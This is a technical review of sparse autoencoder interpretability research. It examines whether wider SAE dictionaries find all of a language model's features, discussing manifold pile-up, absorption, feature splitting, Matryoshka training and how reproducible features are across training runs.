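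$$L = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs, $n_i$ is the number of latents assigned to it, and $L_i$ is the loss on that feature when it occurs. An ideal SAE divides its $N$ latents to minimize the total.

The simplest features are discrete, which means they are either absent or present at a fixed strength. One latent is enough for each, so the best choice is to cover the $N$ most common features. If the frequency of feature $i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the features left out contribute an error proportional to

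$$\sum_{i>N} i^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{N^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

Here the reconstruction error follows a power law in the number of latents, with no floor. Each new latent captures a new feature, so if GPT-4's features were like this, falling error would be good evidence of progress toward a complete dictionary.

Other features may be manifolds, which vary continuously, such as position on a circle. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as the SAEs divided the circle among more latents, each responding to a shorter arc. The circle took up dozens of latents before the loss leveled off.

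Suppose that every feature is a manifold whose loss falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. At the best division, one more latent must reduce the total by the same amount wherever it goes. This reduction is $\beta\, p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, so

$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

| Case | Total loss | Number of features found |
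|---|---|---|
| $\alpha < \beta$ | Falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ | Grows in proportion to $N$ |
| $\beta < \alpha$ | Falls as $N^{-\beta}$ | Grows as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ |

When $\beta$ is smaller, latents concentrate on the most common manifolds. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, ten times as many latents cover only five times as many features, and the most common feature takes up about a third of the latents in any wide SAE.

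One manifold can be enough to cause this. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues where $\alpha$ was 0.5 and only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features. A rough calculation with $\beta = 0.05$ gives the same number. Once the manifold has 97 million latents, adding another reduces its loss by about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, roughly what the SAE would gain by finding the three-millionth most common feature.

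Michaud and colleagues adapted this model from Brill, who used it to explain why neural networks themselves follow scaling laws. In Brill's version, a network divides its capacity among clusters of data rather than among features. Brill models the clusters with percolation theory, which studies how clusters form when neighboring points are connected at random. Near a critical density of connections, cluster sizes follow a power law. For high-dimensional data, Brill derives $\alpha = 1$ and, for ReLU networks, an exponent of 1 for the loss on each cluster. These values fall on the boundary between the two cases, but they needn't apply to SAEs.

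For convenience, Michaud and colleagues' model assumes that the features' directions are all at right angles, which is impossible under superposition. The model also uses a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed $k$, so it can't explain why the exponent and floor in OpenAI's law depend on $k$.

### Do latents pile up in real SAEs?

To estimate $\alpha$, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fired. Between the 100th and 10,000th latents, the frequencies fell with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57. In their model the frequencies fall with an exponent of $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be about −0.3 to −0.4. They instead reported an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7, which appears to be a slip. Taken literally, the negative values would put the SAEs in the harmless case, at least over that range of frequencies. But latents aren't features, and the frequencies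 of rarer features must eventually fall faster, or their sum would grow without limit. A more speculative estimate, from the scaling laws of language models, gives an $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34.

The value of $\beta$ depends on the shape of the manifold. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the distance from the center also varied, the loss leveled off at about two latents per dimension. The SAEs learned one latent for the positive direction of each axis and one for the negative, like the toy SAE in the first section. Features in real models seem to vary in strength too, so Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the strongest argument against a pile-up.

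This result may not apply to OpenAI's SAEs, because Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. In those SAEs, a latent fires when its score passes a fixed threshold, so a latent tuned to a narrow arc at one radius responds to a wider arc at a larger radius. TopK instead keeps the latents with the $k$ highest scores. Doubling the strength of the input doubles every score but leaves the ranking unchanged, so TopK latents could divide up a manifold even when its radius varies. Training could also favor this, because using fewer latents for one feature leaves more of the $k$ for others.

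If many latents shared one small manifold, their directions should be very similar. In Gemma Scope SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a near-duplicate. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbor, but in the one the researchers examined, those neighbors were all dead. This is evidence against many latents sharing a very simple manifold, such as a circle. It is weaker evidence against them sharing a complicated one, because even 10,000 latents spread over a sphere in eight dimensions would have nearest-neighbor similarities of only about 0.9.

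Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied known manifolds in the open model Llama 3.1 8B, including days of the week, colors, temperatures and years. They trained five SAE designs, including TopK, and measured how many latents it took to reconstruct each manifold. An efficient SAE would need only one latent for each dimension the manifold occupies, but these SAEs needed many more. Many latents responded only to part of a manifold. In the manifold for years, some latents fired on a particular final digit and others carried information about the decade.

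So real SAEs, including TopK ones, do spend extra latents on manifolds. But Bhalla and colleagues didn't measure how the number of extra latents grows with width or whether they leave fewer latents for rarer features. Their experiments on 48 artificial manifolds also suggest that the problem depends on $k$, since the SAEs represented the manifolds most compactly at about $k = 4$ and used more redundant latents at higher values. Neither this evidence nor the earlier work by Michaud and colleagues settles whether real SAEs pile up latents in the harmful way.

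### Similar errors, different features

Experiments with known features show that reconstruction error is a poor guide to how many features an SAE has found. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while three other SAE designs recovered less than a tenth with about the same error. The artificial activations combined 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, and each SAE had one latent for every feature. Some features were much more common than others, and nearly all the recovered ones were among the most common. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent. BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active latents, found 3 of the 3,200 features while explaining about 67 percent of the variance.

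An ideal SAE in the competition model would have found all 3,200 discrete features, so these failures come from training, not a shortage of latents. In *SynthSAEBench*, Matching Pursuit SAEs even lowered the error without learning the true features. They choose latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next, and they exploited chance overlaps between feature directions.

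These experiments compare different designs at a single width, but whole scaling curves can be just as misleading. The next table compares two hypothetical explanations of the GPT-4 curve at $k = 32$. In the first, OpenAI's law is exactly right, each latent finds one discrete feature, and the floor of 0.20 has nothing to do with missing features. In the second, some common features are manifolds, and the error is

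$$0.691\,M^{-0.05} + 5.83\,D^{-0.5}$$

where $M$ latents go to the manifolds and $D$ latents find one discrete feature each. The division between them minimizes the error. The exponents are the $\beta$ and $\alpha$ from the examples above, and the two multipliers make the curves meet at 8,192 and 131,072 latents. Neither formula makes sense for very small SAEs, where the predicted error exceeds 1.

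| Latents | Error, one feature per latent | Error, with manifolds | Discrete features found, with manifolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 5,200 |
| 32,768 | 0.474 | 0.471 | 17,000 |
| 131,072 | 0.419 | 0.419 | 52,000 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.31 | 2 million |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.25 | 37 million |
| 1 trillion | 0.22 | 0.17 | 4.8 billion |

Within OpenAI's measured range, the two curves differ by less than 0.004. At a billion latents, they give the same error to two decimal places, but the first SAE has found 27 times as many discrete features as the second. At a trillion latents, the SAE with the lower error has found about 1/200 as many discrete features as the other.

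## Tests of whether wider dictionaries find every feature

Two SAEs with the same reconstruction error can find very different numbers of features, so several groups have looked for the features directly. Some checked whether an SAE has a latent for each concept on a list. Others compared the latents of SAEs with different widths or different random starting weights. None of these tests used GPT-4, and only Anthropic's included SAEs as wide as OpenAI's largest.

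### Which concepts get a latent

For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. The SAEs used ReLU with an L1 penalty and had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance.

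To search for a concept, the team gave Claude a phrase ending in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that were most active on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent from text that activated it. A person then judged whether the explanation identified the concept, or part of it, as what the latent mainly responded to. A latent explained as "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" didn't count as a Feynman latent, but one explained with "especially Richard Feynman" barely did.

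Claude could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the team found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs, even in the widest SAE.

Whether a concept had a latent depended mainly on how often it appeared in text. The team took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted them in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Common names almost always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. In all three SAEs, a name had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The widest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so this threshold was roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. The thresholds were similar across the four categories.

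By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. OpenAI's largest SAE has roughly 15 million live latents, so if the rule also holds for GPT-4, the SAE should have latents for about half of the concepts that occur once in 15 million tokens.

This is the best evidence that wider dictionaries add real concepts in a predictable order, but it comes from only three SAEs, whose numbers of live latents span a factor of about 12. All the concepts were single words with one main meaning, so the evidence doesn't cover concepts like sarcasm, which can't be counted by searching for a word. The rule is also compatible with latents piling up on manifolds, as described in the previous section. If $\beta$ is 0.05 in that model, the threshold frequency falls as $N^{-1.05}$, which is too close to $1/N$ to tell apart with these three SAEs.

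Templeton and colleagues note that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. In OpenAI's trend, the number of training tokens grows more slowly than that. An SAE with a trillion latents would train on about 370 trillion tokens, so a concept that occurs once in a trillion tokens would appear about 370 times. But a collection of, say, 15 trillion tokens contains that concept only about 15 times. Reusing stored activations, which worked well for Koriagin and colleagues at ordinary widths, would only repeat those 15 examples.

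Anthropic's team had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has, and wasn't sure that finding "all the features" was the right way to frame the goal. They thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short. With their methods, finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model.

### Features too rare to find

Chris Olah, who led this research at Anthropic, roughly estimated how many features remained to be found in the July 2024 *Circuits Updates*. The widest SAE had latents for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops in the city and could answer questions about which streets intersect. Olah estimated that each neighborhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features as the roughly 13 million already found. That would be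 more than a billion, at the low end of OpenAI's "billions or trillions".

The same argument applies to people. Claude knew who Olah was, but the SAE was far from having a latent for him. A model might also have features for passages it has memorized, and these could be numerous and extremely rare. Olah compared such features to dark matter because they might be the great majority of all features, though each is less important since it comes up so seldom. Without a big improvement in efficiency, it may be practically impossible to find features below some frequency.

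A model may not need a separate feature for each thing it knows, although the argument assumes it does. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model with features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" can identify New York City without a dedicated feature, and an SAE with those two latents would preserve the information. Claude may likewise store facts about a coffee shop in its weights and represent the shop, when it comes up, as a combination of more general features, so it could know far more facts than it has features. It may also represent some of the missing London boroughs only as combinations, so their absence does not necessarily mean that the SAE missed features.

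### New latents and finer versions of old ones

When an SAE gets wider, some of its latents represent features that a narrower SAE missed, and others divide up what the narrower SAE already covered. Researchers call this division feature splitting. Anthropic's 1-million-latent SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the 4-million one had two, and the 34-million one had eleven. The two wider SAEs also had a group of latents about earthquakes that didn't seem related to any of the nearest latents in the narrowest one.

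*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called stitching to separate the two kinds of latent. It inserts a latent from a wide SAE into a narrower one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent has added information that the narrow SAE lacked. If the error rises, the stitched SAE is representing the same information twice, and the new latent should replace an old one instead.

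Testing every combination would take too long, so the team sorted latents by how closely their writing directions matched those in the narrow SAE. A latent without a close match usually lowers the error, and one with a close match usually raises it. For GPT-2 small, they called a latent "novel" if its cosine similarity to every latent in the narrow SAE was below 0.7. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, the best cutoff was 0.4.

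One test used eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the layer OpenAI used, with 768 to 98,304 latents. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 were novel compared with the 768-latent SAE. Adding those 657 to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10 percent. One of them responds to "make sure", and the smaller SAE's error was unusually high wherever that latent was active.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) cites the stitching study as finding that only a third of the latents are novel when an SAE's width doubles. If the width grows from $n$ to $2n$, a third of the larger dictionary equals two thirds of the $n$ added latents. Most of the added capacity therefore captures new information, and the rest describes in finer detail what the smaller dictionary already covered.

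The novel latents show that the narrower SAEs were incomplete, but not how far the wider ones are from complete. Leask and colleagues studied only two small models and no SAE with more than about 100,000 latents. Researchers would have to track the share of novel latents over many more doublings of SAE width to see whether new information ever runs out.

### Latents made of other latents

Some of the latents that weren't novel resembled several latents in the narrower SAE. This can happen because combining features makes a description sparser. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square", while an SAE with nine latents can give each combination its own latent and activate only one.

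In a TopK SAE, using one latent for a combination of two features frees one of the $k$ active latents for something else, so a wider SAE can lower its error without representing anything new. Ten colors and ten shapes give 100 combinations, and adding ten textures brings the total to 1,000, although there are only 30 basic features. A dictionary that learns combinations could therefore keep growing long after it had captured every basic feature.

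Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 writing directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The direction for rugby included parts for sports, Ireland and words starting with R.

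As a check, the team gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, explanations of the parts and asked it to pick the original latent from five candidates. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the team replaced the meta-SAE's directions with those of the ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstructions got only slightly worse.

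Many latents in the wide SAE are therefore partly combinations of things a narrow SAE had already found. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the writing directions. The rest of the Einstein direction could be error or something specific to Einstein that the parts don't cover. The experiment also doesn't show whether GPT-2 itself uses Einstein as a single unit, because it covered only the SAE's directions, not how later layers respond to them.

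### Absorption

A wide SAE can also lose part of a feature that a narrower one had captured. In a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" was active instead, and its writing direction included a small part of the "starts with S" direction.

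The "starts with S" component was about a fifth as strong in the "short" latent as in the main latent, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so the two latents contributed similar amounts of it. Removing the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When the researchers first subtracted the "starts with S" component from that latent, removing the rest had no significant effect. The "short" latent had therefore replaced the main latent for this one word, which is why the researchers call the effect absorption.

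Absorption happens because it makes the SAE sparser. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are features with perpendicular directions, each present with strength 1. Using a separate latent for each gives an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent that points along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.4. With TopK, the merged latent uses one of the $k$ places instead of two.

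Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, as "short" does with "starts with S", it merged the two. The SAE had the right number of latents and the features were simple directions, so the failure came from the sparsity penalty. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setup.

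To measure absorption in language models, researchers trained a probe to recognize first letters and looked for words that the probe classified correctly but the SAE's first-letter latents missed. They counted a miss as absorption only if a single other latent was clearly responsible for the model's ability to identify the letter. This measure excludes cases where several latents are jointly responsible or where the main latent is only weakly active, so it probably underestimates absorption. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including TopK SAEs trained on Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, it was more common with 65,000 latents than with 16,000, and in sparser SAEs.

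Counting latents for known concepts would not reveal this problem. An SAE with a latent for "starts with S" would pass that test even though the latent fails to fire on some words that start with S, and nobody can predict from its label which words it misses. Each additional word that gets its own latent may create another gap.

Anthropic's July 2024 update describes an early attempt to find gaps in the Claude SAEs. Researchers had Claude search 160,000 text snippets for passages relevant to a latent's supposed concept, then checked whether the latent was active in them. The latents didn't match their concepts perfectly, and there was some evidence that several latents covered a broad topic together. The sample had too few mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to test the latent for it, so checking very rare latents this way would take far more text.

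### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, remove much of the incentive for absorption. Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and require the first few thousand to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. Apart from an auxiliary loss for dead latents, the training loss is

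$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. For Gemma-2-2B, the group sizes $\mathcal{M}$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. If "starts with S" is in the first group and "short" is in the last, the first group can't rely on the "short" latent, so leaving a gap would increase its error.

With an average of 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK spread each letter over three. But it explained 70 percent of the variance, compared with 72 percent for BatchTopK, and took about 50 percent longer to train.

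These results count against the view that gaps and splitting are unavoidable in wide dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues say the method makes it possible to train "arbitrarily large SAEs" with interpretable features, but they tested widths only up to 65,536, which is 1/256 the width of OpenAI's largest SAE. The experimenter also chooses the group sizes, which determine how general the first latents have to be. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training also doesn't guarantee that separate runs will find the same important features.

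### Different starting points, different features

If a model has one correct list of features, SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn mostly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with pairs of SAEs that saw identical data in the same order. Each SAE in the first pair had 32,768 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens of activations from an MLP (the part of a layer that contains the neurons) in Pythia-160M.

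They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of the latents were shared, and only 30 percent were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

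Partial overlap would be unsurprising if each SAE had room for only part of a longer list of features. If each run found a random 42 percent of a fixed list, the list would have about 78,000 features. But Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, and under that assumption only about 1 percent of an SAE's latents would be missing from all eight others ($0.58^8$). The actual figure was about 35 percent. So some latents turn up in almost every run and many others hardly ever recur. Either there is a very large pool of features, each of which an SAE seldom finds, or many latents don't correspond to anything on a fixed list.

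Latents that appeared in more of the SAEs were easier to interpret on average, but some that appeared in only one SAE were also interpretable. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run can therefore miss interpretable latents even when the dictionary has room for them.

The overlap fell as SAEs got wider and as $k$ increased, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, TopK SAEs overlapped less than ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, even at similar sparsity. Leask and colleagues found that 94 percent of latents had a close match in another SAE of the same size, perhaps partly because their SAEs used a sparsity penalty, most were narrower, and the team compared only writing directions. OpenAI's largest SAE used TopK, was very wide and stopped training early, all of which should reduce the overlap. A second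 run from a different starting point might have produced a quite different dictionary, perhaps with almost the same error. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that SAEs with similar functional behavior don't necessarily learn the same features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independently trained SAE, across several models, widths and SAE designs. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns.

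Their experiments on artificial data suggest why unstable latents aren't just noise. If a feature occupies several dimensions, different SAEs can find the same subspace but divide it among latents differently. Counting shared latents then understates how much the SAEs overlap, and a better test of completeness would count subspaces.

### Is there a list to complete?

An optimist can attribute most of these findings to limited dictionary size and imperfect training. The frequency threshold moves as predicted when the dictionary grows, and most of the capacity added by each doubling goes to new information. Matryoshka training greatly reduces absorption, and the latents that change between runs matter least to the model. On this view, a complete dictionary exists, but it would take a great deal of compute to train, and its rarest entries may be unattainable.

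Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE width produces a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They recommend trying several widths and choosing whichever suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard an SAE's latents as one useful way of dividing up the activations, with categories that can always be divided further.

The frequency rule is compatible with both positions. An SAE might learn a latent for any pattern that occurs often enough, whether or not the language model treats that pattern as a unit. In that case, the threshold would keep moving as the rule predicts, but no dictionary would be wide enough to cover every pattern, because there is always a rarer one. For example, a dictionary with a latent for a borough could still lack one for a street in it, and a wider dictionary with the street could lack a coffee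 shop on that street.

To decide between the two, researchers need evidence about the model's own computation. They could take a latent for a London borough, remove the parts that a meta-SAE attributes to more general concepts, and test whether later layers still respond to what remains. If they do, the borough probably has its own feature; otherwise, the latent is just a convenient label for a combination. The "short" experiment tested a latent this way, but only for one component, and nobody appears to have done it systematically across widths.

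### Neurons instead of a learned dictionary

Some researchers have recently questioned whether a vast learned dictionary is necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE latents, and they used neurons to trace how the model produces its outputs. They also argue that not all neuron-based representations are hard to interpret.

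In Anthropic's earlier tests on Claude 3 Sonnet, however, randomly chosen neurons were much harder to interpret than randomly chosen latents. For 82 percent of the latents in the 1-million-latent SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

Neurons avoid the problem of an endless list. GPT-2 small has 36,864, and together they reproduce the output of its MLPs exactly. But a complete list of neurons isn't a list of concepts, because a model could represent a London borough through many neurons that each have a clear role of their own. And OpenAI's SAEs describe the residual stream, which has no neurons.
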